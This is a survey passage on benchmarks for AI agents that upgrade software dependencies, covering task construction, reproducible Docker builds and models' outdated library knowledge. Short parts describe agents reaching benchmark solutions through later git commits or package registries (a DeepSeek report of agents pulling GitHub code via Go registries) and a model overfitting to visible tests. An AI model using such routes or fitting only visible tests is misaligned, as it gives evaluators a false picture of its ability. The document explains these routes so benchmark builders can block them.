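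The agent starts with the new version of the library installed and the project's code as it was before the migration, which is roughly *b* ⊕ *m* in Luo and colleagues' notation. One task is to make dsp, a Stanford library for programming with language models, work with version 1.0 or later of OpenAI's Python package. A language model wrote the task description from the original pull request, with instructions to leave out the solution. The description covers what fails under the new version and what must keep working, including cached results and the settings for Microsoft's Azure cloud, but the agent has to find the affected code.

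The result depends on two groups of tests. Fail-to-pass tests fail before the developer's patch and must pass afterwards. Pass-to-pass tests pass before the patch and must still pass afterwards.

In DepBench, an agent can fail because it never changes the version or because the new version conflicts with another library. Neither can happen in DepMigrate, so its tasks mostly test whether an agent can adapt code. This makes failures easier to interpret, but a team that wants its upgrades done needs an agent that can also change the version and resolve conflicts.

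Luo and colleagues object that some of BeyondSWE's migration tasks are not upgrades. They cite pull request 181 of Groq's openbench, which reorganises the evaluation of multiple-choice questions and corrects answer scoring. Such a task can pass BeyondSWE's checks because every run uses the new version of the library, and a test for an ordinary bug fails before the fix and passes after it whichever version is installed. Running the fixed code on the old version, as DepBench does, would probably have exposed the mistake.

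Luo and colleagues name only this one case, and Chen, Meng and colleagues had four engineers look for exactly this problem, so it is hard to say how many such tasks remain. (Luo and colleagues also give the size of DepMigrate as 120 tasks, which is its number of repositories.)

They also object to the task descriptions, because text derived from the developer's patch can contain hints about the new function or the direction of the repair. DepBench avoids this by using one template for all its instructions, but an agent may then not learn what the hidden tests expect, as with ArcadeDB. A description like the one for dsp gives the agent more information, including things that someone doing a real upgrade would have to find out.

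### Writing the next release of a library

Unlike the tasks so far, *SWE-CHAIN* (2026) has the agent develop a library rather than update code that uses one. For example, the agent receives version 8.2.0 of the Python test tool pytest and has to write version 8.2.1 from a list of requirements. One requirement is that pytest must not crash when the project contains an unreadable folder outside the tests that the user selected. The agent then builds 8.2.2 on its own 8.2.1, so its mistakes carry over unless it repairs them.

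The set has 12 such chains from nine Python packages, among them Flask, urllib3 and xarray, with 155 steps from one release to the next. One of the longer chains goes from Flask 2.0.0 to 2.3.3 in 17 steps.

Release notes alone are too vague to work from, so the researchers had GPT-5.4 match each changed passage of code to an entry in the notes and write a requirement from the two together. The model wrote another 95 requirements from changes that matched no entry, bringing the total to 1,660. Around one requirement in seventeen therefore describes something the release notes leave out, so developers who rely on the notes when upgrading a library may miss relevant changes.

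The researchers ran the new release's test suite on both official versions to find the tests that belong to each step. Tests that fail on the old code and pass on the new code measure whether the agent met the requirements. The remaining tests show whether the agent broke something that worked after its previous step.

In SWE-Chain, the agent writes changes that other people would later have to adapt to. Despite the word "upgrades" in the title, the agent doesn't adapt a program to a changed dependency. The results are relevant to upgrade work because they show whether an agent can keep a program working through many rounds of change, as in the staged migrations of *Multi-step SWE*, but they show little about whether it can repair a project after a library changes.

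### Upgrades that merged pull requests leave out

A merged pull request has the great advantage of proving that the task has a solution. However, merged pull requests cover only upgrades that somebody found worth the trouble. In another project, a bot proposed almost the same upgrade as in js-wacz, but the pull request, *build(deps): bump glob from 8.1.0 to 10.3.12*, was closed without being merged. A search for merged pull requests, like Luo and colleagues', would miss it.

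Difficulty is a common reason for closing an upgrade pull request, though bots also close their own when a newer version comes out. Pasiunaite and colleagues cite a study of 306 updates that bots proposed for Maven projects and developers rejected after a discussion. In 51.3% of them, the developers were concerned about incompatibility, such as failing builds or conflicts between libraries. Benchmarks of merged upgrades probably contain too few cases where a team looked at the work and gave up, which are the cases where an agent would be most useful.

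BUMP does not have this gap, since a pull request could qualify even if it was never merged. But the repairs are missing, so if an agent fails on a BUMP update, the agent may be weak or the update may be impossible.

Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their search also misses upgrades that people start by hand. This omission probably matters most for large migrations, because a team moving from Spring Boot 2 to 3 is more likely to plan a separate project than to add commits to a bot's pull request.

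Some upgrades break a program without failing any test. Spotify reported in September 2026 that an automated upgrade had passed its checks but failed after deployment, affecting users. Luo and colleagues cite this failure as a reason for their work, but an upgrade like that would become a DepBench task only if the maintainers had noticed the problem before merging and written a test for it.

Merged repairs are also public, so a model may have seen the js-wacz commit during training, even if the commit is hidden while the agent works.

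Tasks can also be built without relying on past upgrades. For VulnBump, Pasiunaite and colleagues took 43 repositories at commits with known security holes and used a scanner from their company, Snyk, to recommend upgrades. This gave 307 tasks, including the easy upgrades that DepBench filters out. For 144 of the tasks, installing the recommended version was enough. All three agents that Pasiunaite and colleagues tested in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 5.5 failed on 23 upgrades, mostly of Spring, Spring Boot and the web framework Dropwizard. Some of these 23 may have no solution that keeps the old tests passing, because the scanner can find a version without the security hole but cannot determine whether the project will run on it.

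## Making the build environment repeatable

The checks in the last two sections compare test runs and attribute any difference to the upgrade. That is valid only if nothing else changed between the runs, and often something did. A build downloads most of its parts from servers that other people run, so a project that passed its tests last year can fail today even if nobody has edited its code. An agent working on the project would then be blamed for a failure it didn't cause.

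### How an untouched build stops working

The best-known reason that builds of the same code differ is the version range, which lets a newer library into the build without an edit. Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) add in *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem* that version conflicts make this worse. When two libraries need different versions of a third, the build tool picks one by its own rules, and its choice can differ between builds.

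Maven also has snapshot versions, unfinished builds whose names end in `-SNAPSHOT`. Developers can replace a snapshot under the same name or remove it. One failure that Reyes and colleagues collected for BUMP comes from google-cloud-java, which moved a library to version 3.1.1-SNAPSHOT. Maven Central did not have that version, so the build stopped before compiling anything. Developers sometimes withdraw finished releases too, for instance after finding a serious bug.

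The operating system under the build can change as well. Most benchmarks use Docker, which packs a program with everything it needs into an image and runs the image as an isolated container. A Dockerfile contains the instructions for building an image, and its first line names a base image, such as `maven:3.9-eclipse-temurin-17`. The part after the colon is a tag, which the publishers can attach to a newer image at any time. F-Droid, an app store that compiles Android apps from source code, has a similar problem because its build machines run Debian Linux, and a new major release of Debian can change the default Java version.

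An old image contains an old list of trusted certificate authorities, so downloads fail once a server switches to an authority that is missing from the list. Some projects also keep a certificate for their tests in the repository. When it expires, the tests start to fail, even if all the downloads have been saved.

Finally, downloads can fail because a server limits requests, as Maven Central does. One failed download could make the search for a base commit in *MigrationBench* settle on an older commit than the right one, so Liu and colleagues ran each search twice. This throttling had also made some working projects look broken, which excluded them before the search began. The second search helps only with choosing the base commit. The agent and the final evaluation also run Maven, and Liu and colleagues warn of false failures there too, though they consider the problem minor for their 300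 selected repositories.

### How quickly builds decay

In *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2026) repeated 5,298 Docker builds that had succeeded on GitHub's servers between July and October 2023. Less than two years after the original builds, only 3,836 (72%) still succeeded. A missing base image caused just 43 of the failures.

A successful build may contain different software from the original. Malka and colleagues could compare 1,096 rebuilt images with the originals. In half of them, at least 22.6% of the packages had changed version, and only 70 images had exactly the same packages and versions. Most of the changes were small, but a benchmark of upgrades must start from the exact old version.

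F-Droid's apps lasted longer, with Nanni and colleagues successfully rebuilding 83% of 18,904 app versions published between 2018 and 2026. Missing dependencies caused 76% of the failures. Of the versions that built, 94% were bit-for-bit identical to the originals. The average project's success rate is probably lower, since F-Droid had already confirmed that all of these versions could be rebuilt exactly. The same group found in other work that packages for Nix, a system that records every input of a build, could be rebuilt in more than 99% of cases, so builds don't have to stop working as they age.

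The worst figure comes from *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026), which found that only 56% of 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile produced an image at all. Some of those Dockerfiles may never have worked, so decay may not explain all the failures.

*Taming the Drift* (2026) classified 1,040 cases in which a Dockerfile no longer matched its project. Application dependencies and the build accounted for 65.4% of them, and the system and its environment for 15.1%.

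Malka and colleagues found that following the usual advice, such as pinning every version, explained only about 5% of the variation in whether an image could be rebuilt. A pinned version cannot be installed if the server has deleted it. It is safer to save the finished image, and in more than one place, since 2,079 of the 3,620 original images that Malka and colleagues looked for had disappeared from their registries.

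### Saving the downloads with the failure

For each update, BUMP stores two finished container images, one with the project before the update and one with the project after it. To make each image, Reyes and colleagues started a container with fixed versions of Java, Git and Maven, copied the project into it and ran `mvn clean test -B`. Maven keeps a copy of everything it downloads, so the container then held the libraries and build plugins the command had used. The researchers deleted the Git history to save space and saved the container as a new image. The median pair takes up 733 MB.

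They ran all 1,142 images with the network switched off, and every update produced the same passes and failures as before. The images are on GitHub's registry, with a backup in the research archive Zenodo.

Saving the downloads from a failed build preserves the failure well, but it is less useful for testing a repair. An agent trying another release of a library won't find it in the saved downloads. If compilation failed, Maven never reached the test step, so the plugins for running tests are probably missing too. An upgrade task needs the downloads for both the old and the new version.

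### A container for a Java 8 to 17 task

The Dockerfile below prepares such a task for an invented project. The `old` folder contains the project on Java 8, and `migrated` contains a version already moved to Java 17.

```dockerfile
# Starting point: Maven with Java 17, and Java 8 beside it
FROM maven:3.9-eclipse-temurin-17@sha256:... AS base
COPY --from=eclipse-temurin:8-jdk@sha256:... /opt/java/openjdk /opt/java8
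COPY settings.xml /usr/share/maven/conf/settings.xml

# Temporary stage: run both builds once to fill the cache in /m2
FROM base AS downloads
COPY old /old
RUN cd /old && JAVA_HOME=/opt/java8 mvn -B clean verify
COPY migrated /migrated
RUN cd /migrated && mvn -B clean verify

# The agent's image: both sets of libraries, but only the old code
FROM base
COPY --from=downloads /m2 /m2
COPY old /workspace
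WORKDIR /workspace
CMD ["mvn", "-B", "-o", "clean", "verify"]
```

The dots after `sha256:` stand for a digest, a 64-character code that Docker computes from the image's contents. Publishers can move the tag to another image, but the digest always identifies the same image.

The agent needs Java 17 to build the migrated project. Java 8 is also installed so the agent can check how the program behaved before the migration, for example how it printed a date. The `JAVA_HOME` variable determines which version Maven uses.

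The two `RUN` lines in the middle stage fill the cache and check the task. If the old project fails on Java 8 or the migrated one fails on Java 17, Docker stops and produces no image. The middle stage also keeps the solution out of the final image. Docker stores an image in layers, so if the last stage copied in `migrated` and then deleted it, anyone with the image could still recover the solution from the earlier layer.

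The agent can still guess from the cache which version the solution uses, for example if the Spring Boot folder in `/m2` contains 2.1.0 and 3.2.5.

A benchmark like *MigrationBench* has no migrated version, so nobody knows in advance which libraries an agent will want. The usual answer is a registry mirror, a server that passes on requests to Maven Central and keeps a copy of each file it fetches. The file `settings.xml` sets the cache folder and the mirror's address:

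```xml
<settings>
  <localRepository>/m2</localRepository>
  <mirrors>
    <mirror>
      <id>task-mirror</id>
      <mirrorOf>*</mirrorOf>
      <url>https://mirror.example/maven</url>
    </mirror>
  </mirrors>
</settings>
```

The asterisk in Maven's `mirrorOf` setting sends every request to the mirror, including requests meant for other repositories listed in the project's `pom.xml`. A thousand agents can then request the same library while Maven Central receives one request, which removes most of the throttling.

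A mirror can also hide releases published after a chosen date. Without a date limit, two agents tested a year apart would choose from different versions, and their scores would not be comparable. npm has an option to set this limit, `--before`, and the Python package manager uv has `--exclude-newer`. Maven has no such option, so the mirror has to apply the limit.

### Repeated runs

The last line of the Dockerfile is the test command, and `-o` makes Maven work offline. Before the task goes into a benchmark, its builder can run the command several times on the unmodified project:

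```bash
for i in 1 2 3 4 5; do
  docker run --rm --network none -e JAVA_HOME=/opt/java8 task
done
```

All five runs should pass. If one fails, a test may be flaky, meaning it passes or fails at random. Five failures suggest that something is missing from the cache or that a test needs the network.

Five runs miss many flaky tests. If a test fails in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a test that fails half the time, five runs give a 97% chance. For one that fails one time in ten, the chance is only 41%, and reaching 95% would take 29 runs. BUMP's three runs per operating system could easily have missed tests that rarely fail.

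Repeated runs on one machine also share its hardware, network and date, so they can miss failures that occur only on other machines. In one BUMP candidate, pay-connector, a test that looks up the hostname for an IP address passed on Linux but failed on Windows.

*Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (Ding, Tong and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a changed environment affects results more than chance does. The researchers re-ran 1,929 old evaluations of a coding agent on bug-fixing tasks, three times each. Only two gave different results across the three runs, even though the tests had a normal share of the processor, but in 23 cases the new result consistently differed from the recorded one. Nine of these involved tests that fetch a web page, which succeeded in the original runs but could not in containers without a network. Rebuilding the images changed the result in 16 cases (0.83%).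 The tasks come from three well-kept Python projects that other researchers had already screened, so a new collection of repositories would probably give less repeatable results.

### Who writes the Dockerfile

The project in the example needs only Java and Maven. Real projects also need system libraries, databases or a particular compiler, and someone has to find out which.

*SWE-CHAIN* uses one handwritten Dockerfile for each of its 12 chains. Each Dockerfile pins the Python interpreter and the libraries that all releases in the chain share, but lets the versions of other libraries vary by release. One image can then run the tests of every release in the chain. The researchers accepted an image if no release had setup errors and fewer than 0.25% of its tests failed. Writing Dockerfiles by hand would be impractical for thousands of repositories.

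Pasiunaite and colleagues used the simplest method for *VulnBump*, one standard image per language (Java 17, Node 20 or Python 3.11) with no adjustments for individual projects. Of 767 candidates, 508 could download their dependencies, and 475 also compiled where necessary. Only 199 could run at least one test, and 141 passed more than 85% of their tests. Most Python projects that used pip failed because they needed an outside service such as a database. The remaining tasks are reliable, but they over-represent projects that are easy to set up.

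Chen, Meng and colleagues gave the job to an agent for *BeyondSWE*. The agent starts in an empty Ubuntu container with the project as it was before the migration. It tries to run the tests, reads the errors, installs what is missing and tries again until the tests run. The useful commands from its history then become a Dockerfile:

```
pytest                          error: pg_config executable not found
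apt-get install -y libpq-dev    kept
pip install psycopg2==2.9.9     kept
pip install pytset              error: typing mistake, dropped
pytest                          tests run
```

This invented history would leave two installation lines. Chen, Meng and colleagues then build an image from the Dockerfile alone, because the agent's own container may depend on a step that the history doesn't show. They use this image for the five test runs that screen out unstable tasks.

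Other projects follow the same approach with variations. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) starts from ready-made images for common language versions, such as Java 11, 17 and 21, and uses one setup for all tasks from the same repository. Sharing a setup saves a lot of work on bug fixes, but two upgrade tasks from one repository may need different libraries or language versions. *Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026), which builds tasks from developers' recorded sessions with agents, gives the setup agent the commands that the developer's agent ran most often. It also tells the setup agent that the network will be off during the tests and that a fresh copy of the repository will replace the project folder. Any libraries that npm installed inside that folder would be lost, so they have to be installed elsewhere.

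Setting up a build environment is hard for models. *Multi-Docker-Eval* (2025) found that most failures of setup agents happened while Docker was building the image and only 2.63% came later. The stronger models it tested wrote better test scripts but were hardly better at avoiding Docker errors. Models have improved a great deal since then, so this may no longer hold.

In all of these projects the environment is complete before the upgrade begins. In *Environment-in-the-Loop*, Li, Fei and colleagues (2026) propose having a separate agent change the environment during the migration. A migration agent edits the code and the list of dependencies, and the environment agent builds an image from them, runs the project and sorts the errors. It repairs missing packages itself, sends errors in the code back to the migration agent, and passes unexpected behaviour to a third agent that writes and runs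 tests. Li and colleagues argue that reading the code is not enough, because some calls look the same under versions 1 and 2 of the Python library NumPy and fail only when they run.

The paper reports no experiments, so it's unclear whether three agents would do better than one agent with a command line, which can already install packages and read errors. Upgrades also carry a specific risk, because an environment agent can resolve a conflict between libraries by reinstalling the old version, which undoes the upgrade. The agent would need a rule about which versions it may not change.

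### New versions without the old solution

In an upgrade task built from a public project, the agent needs the new library version. The obvious place to get it is the internet, where the developers' finished upgrade is also public. Bug-fixing tasks mostly avoid this conflict.

The solution may even be on the agent's disk. *MigrationBench* starts each task at an old commit, and the commits in which the developers moved to Java 11 or 17 come after it. In an ordinary clone of the repository, two commands are enough to read them:

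```bash
git log --all --oneline -- pom.xml   # lists later commits too
git show 3f2c9a1:pom.xml             # prints the Java 17 version
```

Pasiunaite and colleagues therefore copy only one commit into the container. Chen, Meng and colleagues remove everything after the starting commit but keep the earlier history, because a developer doing the job could read it too. Reyes and colleagues deleted the `.git` folder, which is the simplest approach, but some builds read that folder, for example to work out a version number. Creating a new Git repository with one commit avoids that problem.

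The benchmarks handle the network differently, depending on how the new version gets to the agent:

| Benchmark | Source of the new version | What the agent cannot reach |
|---|---|---|
| BUMP | Already in the image | Nothing is reachable if the image runs offline |
| BeyondSWE (DepMigrate) | Already in the image | The project's own repository, in search results and in commands |
| *SWE-CHAIN* | The agent writes it | Web search, package installation, GitHub's file server, PyPI |
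| DepBench | The agent downloads it | The project's repository and pull requests |
| VulnBump | The agent downloads it through a cache | GitHub and its mirrors |

*SWE-CHAIN* has to block PyPI, Python's public package registry, because its agent has to write a release that PyPI already offers for download. DepBench and VulnBump cannot block the registry because their agents need it. Luo and colleagues also leave documentation open, which helps an agent learn about the new version. Blocking one repository probably leaves its forks (copies under other accounts) within reach, so VulnBump's block on all of GitHub is more thorough. But some build tools fetch parts of themselves from outside the package registries, so Pasiunaite and colleagues had to put the files for Gradle in place beforehand.

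An open registry can also leak the solution. Ding and colleagues cite a report from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that agents had used Go registry servers to get code from GitHub. Java has the same weakness, because many libraries on Maven Central come with their source code. Many of the projects in *FreshBrew* and *MigrationBench* are libraries, and if one has since published a release for Java 17, an agent could download its source and copy the changes. The mirror should therefore refuse the project's own packages. Hiding releases published after the date of the upgrade would help in DepBench, where the date is known. It would not work for a project whose last Java 8 commit dates from 2016, because the agent needs libraries released after Java 17 came out in 2021.

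Another option is to put everything in the image and switch the network off, but this can reject correct work. Ding and colleagues tested the approach on Go tasks where the developers' solution had changed a library version. They filled the cache with the libraries from that solution and replayed patches by language models that had passed the original tests. The developers' solution passed on all 11 tasks, but 6 of the 15 model patches failed because they needed a library or version missing from the cache. In a task from Flipt, a tool for switching program features on and off, patches from three models added a library for comparing version numbers, in a version that the developers' solution did not include.

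Ding and colleagues picked these tasks because they expected problems, so the 6 in 15 is weak evidence of how common such problems are. In a larger test without this selection, the offline setting rejected none of 59 accepted Go patches. But upgrade tasks are more like the selected ones. In *MigrationBench*, for example, choosing the versions is part of the task, and two good migrations may well choose different ones.

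To fix this, Ding and colleagues supplied the libraries that each patch declared, except the project's own packages, and then ran the tests offline. All six previously rejected patches passed. They also checked whether wrong patches would still fail, but one wrong Python patch passed in one of its three runs. No extra libraries were involved, so a flaky test is the most likely explanation.

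## Outdated library knowledge in models and how to correct it

An agent that can download a new library version still has to know that the version exists and how its interface has changed. Language models often write code for an older version. Benchmarks have measured this since 2024, and researchers have tried to correct it with clearer instructions, version lookup tools, documentation and web search.

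### Why models write code for old versions

A model learns about libraries mostly from the code and documentation in its pretraining data, which contains little or nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. The model therefore cannot recall versions released later. In *MigrationBench*, Liu and colleagues found that their agent sometimes could not identify a dependency's latest major version from memory, particularly if that version was released after the cutoff.

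Models also struggle with library versions released before their training cutoff, because old code outnumbers new code. A ten-year-old function appears in ten years of projects, tutorials and forum answers, while its year-old replacement appears in only a few. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) add in *VersiCode* that libraries often keep old functions working for years, so people keep publishing code that uses them.

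Liang, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *RustEvo²*, give an example from Rust, a language with a new release about every six weeks. Rust 1.77.0, from March 2024, made a method available that safely returns the first few elements of a list. Liang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a task that called for this method, and the model wrote an older pattern, roughly like the first half of this code:

```rust
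// Older pattern
if items.len() >= 4 {
    let first = unsafe { &mut *(items.as_mut_ptr() as *mut [i32; 4]) };
    // use first
}

// Since Rust 1.77.0
if let Some(first) = items.first_chunk_mut::<4>() {
    // use first
}
```

The older pattern still works, but it uses `unsafe`, which turns off some of the compiler's checks. When the prompt mentioned the new method, the model used it correctly. The model's knowledge cutoff was April 2024, a month after the release, so its training data could not have contained much code that uses the new method.

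In an upgrade task, the prompt also biases the model towards the old version, because every file in the project uses the old interface and models tend to continue in the style of the code they see. Wu and colleagues found some evidence for this when they gave models a snippet for one version of a Python library and asked for code that does the same thing in another version. Most of the smaller models did better on this task than when they filled in missing code without a snippet to adapt, but GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, the strongest models in the test, did worse. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different examples and Wu and colleagues scored the text of the answers without running them.

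Wang and colleagues found that models completing Python code often use deprecated functions, which a library still contains but advises against. Liang and colleagues note that the problem was worse in libraries that change quickly.

### Not knowing a version and mixing two versions

A model that has never seen a version and a model that confuses two versions can produce the same faulty code. Misra, Islah and colleagues (2025), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, asked models to draw a chart with version 0.13.0 of the Python library seaborn and to scale its smoothing by 1.5. GPT-4o mini wrote the first of these lines:

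```python
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)         # older versions
sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)  # version 0.13.0
```

Version 0.13.0 replaces the parameter `bw` with `bw_method` and `bw_adjust`, so the answer failed the test. The model would need documentation if its training data didn't cover version 0.13.0, but a reminder or an error message might be enough if the data covered both versions.

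A model can also invent a function that no version ever had. *LibEvoBench* (2026) separates this from confusion between versions by recording which releases made breaking changes to each method. It counts an answer that would be right for another version as confusion, and an answer that fits no version as invention.

### Versions that models have already seen

*GitChameleon 2.0* mainly tests whether models confuse library versions. Misra and colleagues spent over 350 hours writing 328 Python problems, each about a documented breaking change in one of 26 libraries. The versions date from 2014 to 2023, so most of the models tested should have seen them in training. The prompt names the required version, and the tests run with that version installed.

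The strongest models of the time solved about half of the problems on the first attempt: o1 solved 51.2%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 50.0%, GPT-4o 49.1%, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 48.8% and GPT-4.1 48.5%. Some of the failures are probably ordinary programming mistakes, but it is unclear how many, because the benchmark has no comparison set of problems without version changes. Liang and colleagues made such a comparison for Rust, with 50 tasks about functions that had stayed the same and 50 about functions that had changed. Even with a description of the function in the prompt, ten models averaged 72.2% on the unchanged functions and 54.6% on the changed ones, so they failed more than a quarter of the tasks that involved no version change.

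Naming the version in the prompt does little to correct outdated library knowledge. In *VersiCode*, which covers more than 300 Python libraries, Wu and colleagues hid a function or variable name in a piece of code, asked models to fill it in, and ran the completed code against tests.

| GPT-4o's success rate | Version not named | Version named |
|---|---|---|
| Without the file's import lines | 49.72% | 52.80% |
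| With the import lines | 71.01% | 71.15% |

Import lines, which show which libraries the code uses, helped the models far more than the version number did. Wu and colleagues conclude that training had not taught these models to pay much attention to versions. They also grouped a larger set of completions by the library's release year, from 2015 to 2023, and found that the models did worse as releases got more recent. This fits the idea that old code dominates the training data.

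*Beyond Repository Boundaries* (2026) describes a related benchmark, LibEvolutionEval, which tests code completion across versions of eight libraries. Models did better on it when given the documentation for the right version. But *LibEvoBench* criticises LibEvolutionEval because most of its functions never changed and its scoring does not distinguish using the wrong version from inventing a name. Its scores therefore only roughly indicate how often errors come from using the wrong version.

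Amin and colleagues found a similar problem with a language version. Java 11 came out in 2018, so every recent model's training data includes plenty of it. Yet when Mistral's Codestral converted their 45 short functions from Java 8 to Java 11 in September 2025, it removed only 31.82% of the outdated terms and matched the reference answer exactly in five cases, all trivial. The evidence is weak, because nobody compiled or ran the answers, and a converted function can be correct without matching the reference.

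### Versions from after the cutoff

Liang and colleagues tested for missing knowledge more directly. They collected 588 changes from recent Rust releases and 15 popular Rust libraries, and had DeepSeek-V3 write a programming task with tests for each. The tasks don't name the function to use, and the tests check that the code works and uses the current function.

Five models then attempted two groups of tasks: 204 covering changes from July to October 2023, and 220 covering changes from September 2024 to January 2025. The models' training cutoffs lie between October 2023 and July 2024, so none can have been trained on the later changes.

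| Average success rate | Changes before the cutoffs | Changes after the cutoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 56.1% | 32.5% |
| Task and a description of the function | 70.9% | 41.4% |

The models solved almost a third of the later tasks without help, perhaps because they could guess a new function from related older ones.

The gap grew from 23.6 to 29.5 percentage points when the prompt described the new functions. A description should have closed most of the gap if the models lacked only the facts about those functions. Liang and colleagues suggest that models apply a description better if they already know the function. The later tasks may also be harder, which the experiment can't rule out because every model got the same two groups.

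Nearly all of these figures come from models released in 2024 and 2025, several generations behind the current ones. *Beyond Repository Boundaries* includes a newer test, VersionExec, which runs a model's code under both the old and the new version of a library. To build it, the researchers had GPT-5.4 attempt each candidate task without extra information and dropped the tasks where its code worked under both versions. Some tasks remained, so a 2026 model still writes code that fails under at least one version. Because of this selection, VersionExec can't be used to estimate how common such failures are.

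### Retraining and editing models

Developers can move a model's cutoff forward by training on newer data, as they do with every new generation, but the newest library versions will always have the least code. Wu and colleagues therefore suggest increasing the proportion of code for recent versions and labelling each sample with the version it uses. Labels would help because code rarely mentions its library versions, which are usually listed in the manifest. They also suggest continual learning, which trains an existing model on new libraries with methods that keep it from forgetting the old ones. They did not test any of these proposals.

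Knowledge editing changes particular facts in a trained model without retraining it. Misra and colleagues describe CodeUpdateArena, a benchmark for this that tests models on invented updates to functions in popular libraries. Because the updates are invented, no model can have learned them beforehand. Real changes may be harder, because they often affect several functions at once and come with incomplete release notes. Misra and colleagues chose documented historical changes for their own benchmark.

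Someone using a commercial model to upgrade a project can't edit the model, so upgrade studies have focused on what to put in the prompt and which tools to provide.

### Stating the goal and supplying the versions

*MigrationBench* shows how much an instruction can matter. Liu and colleagues ran four agents on their 300 selected Java projects. All four used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and received the same request to migrate the code from Java 8 to Java 17. The agents differed in their system prompts, the standing instructions that come before the request, and in the help they had with versions.

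| Agent | Maximal migration | Projects | Model calls per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to make the build pass on Java 17 | 15.33% | 46 | 33.68 |
| Also told to update all dependencies | 45.67% | 137 | 49.22 |
| Also has a version lookup tool | 53.33% | 160 | 59.22 |
| Starts after a script has set the versions | 53.33% | 160 | 52.55 |

The first agent stopped once the build passed, as its instructions allowed. They did not tell it to update the dependencies, which a maximal migration requires. Adding one sentence about dependencies almost tripled the success rate, so most of the first agent's low score came from the missing instruction rather than outdated knowledge.

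The lookup tool takes a library's name and returns the recommended version from a collection. If the library is missing, the agent relies on its own knowledge. The tool added 23 projects, a small enough gain that some of it could be chance. The check uses the latest versions as of November 2024, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out in 2025, so the model had probably seen many of those versions in training. A lookup tool should help more when the required versions are newer than the model.

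The script does the lookup without a model. It goes through the dependencies in pom.xml and replaces the version numbers. A simplified version might look like this:

```python
import xml.etree.ElementTree as ET

URI = "http://maven.apache.org/POM/4.0.0"
M = "{" + URI + "}"
ET.register_namespace("", URI)

latest = {"com.google.guava:guava": "33.3.1-jre"}   # and many more

tree = ET.parse("pom.xml")
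for dep in tree.iter(M + "dependency"):
    name = dep.findtext(M + "groupId") + ":" + dep.findtext(M + "artifactId")
    version = dep.find(M + "version")
    if name in latest and version is not None:
        version.text = latest[name]
tree.write("pom.xml")
```

After this step many projects no longer build, and the agent has to repair them. Its instructions forbid returning to the old versions, which would otherwise be the easiest repair. This approach matched the success rate of the lookup tool with 11% fewer model calls.

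The simplified script misses libraries whose version comes from a parent file and libraries that continue under a new name. For example, the servlet library from the first section moved from `javax.servlet` to `jakarta.servlet`, so a search for the latest version under the old name won't find the newer releases. The agent has to notice the rename itself.

Correct version numbers also don't help much if the model can't adapt the code. With the same script, DeepSeek-V3.1 achieved a maximal migration for only 6.33% of the projects.

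### Documentation and error messages

Developers usually learn about a changed function from its documentation. Misra and colleagues imitated this with retrieval, searching 536 pages of library documentation for each problem and adding the three closest matches to the model's prompt.

In a separate experiment without documentation, each failed answer was run against one simple test, and the model saw the error and could try again. Held-out tests determined the final score in both cases.

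| Model | First answer | With documentation | After an error message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 56.1% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 56.7% | 61.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 58.5% | 63.4% |
| Grok 3 | 48.2% | 54.3% | 67.1% |
| Mistral Medium 3 | 43.6% | 52.4% | 61.3% |

Error messages helped all five models more than documentation did. An upgrade agent gets these messages whenever it builds the project, so the first-answer scores probably overstate its difficulties.

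But an error message can lead to a repair that only satisfies the test that produced it. On its first answers, GPT-4.1 passed the visible tests for 49.1% of the problems and the held-out tests for 48.5%. After seeing the error messages, it passed the visible tests for 76.8% but the held-out tests for only 63.4%.

The search may have limited the gain from documentation. It found only about half of the relevant pages, even though every page in the collection belonged to some problem in the benchmark. Wu and colleagues point out that this kind of search compares texts by meaning, and "torch 2.1.3" and "torch 1.3.2" are very similar by that measure, so it can easily return the page for the wrong version. This problem would be worse in a real collection.

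Retrieval also helped with Rust changes from after the cutoff, raising the average score of five models from 34.9% to 48.4%. Liang and colleagues calculate that this closes about 60% of the gap to the 57.7% average they give for a prompt with exactly the right description. That calculation is doubtful because the 57.7% comes from figures identical to the models' scores on all 588 tasks, including those on older changes.

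How much a description helps seems to depend on the kind of change. In *RustEvo²*, models with a description in the prompt solved 65.8% of the tasks about newly available functions, but 38.0% of the tasks about functions whose behaviour had changed while their name and parameters stayed the same. In *GitChameleon 2.0*, where the models answered without documentation, new features were the hardest kind of change and behaviour changes were the easiest. A model can't use a function that is missing from its training data, and a description largely solves that problem. A change in behaviour is easier to overlook, because the old call still looks correct.

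### Web search during an upgrade

Web search gives an agent much more material than a prepared collection, but much of it is irrelevant. Chen, Meng and colleagues tested web search on DepMigrate, the part of *BeyondSWE* in which the new library version is already installed. They ran GPT-5.4 in Codex, OpenAI's coding harness, with the standard prompt and with one that told the model to combine web search with its coding. The success rate rose from 44.38% to 48.59%, about seven more tasks out of 178.

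The same prompt change raised the rate on bug fixes in scientific software from 41.67% to 61.11%. Migration tasks probably gain less because the agent can already find the answer in the installed library's code.

Chen, Meng and colleagues also tested eight models in a simpler harness, with and without search. On the migration tasks, search improved the scores of five models and lowered those of three, with changes between −2.3 and +5.0 percentage points. One point corresponds to fewer than two tasks, so many of these differences may be due to chance. On two other kinds of task in *BeyondSWE*, fixing bugs in scientific software and writing a whole project from a description, models that searched more did not reliably improve more.

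Search can also introduce the opposite mistake, code for a version that is too new. In one task, an agent had to repair behave-django, a testing tool for the web framework Django, in a repository that uses an old Django version. The agent assumed a newer Django without checking which one the project had, searched for information that fitted its assumption, and changed a method accordingly:

```python
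# The project's Django version
def _pre_setup(self):

# The agent's edit, following a newer version
@classmethod
def _pre_setup(cls):
```

The old version of Django calls this method on each individual test, and the edit made the tests fail. Checking the installed version before searching would have prevented this.

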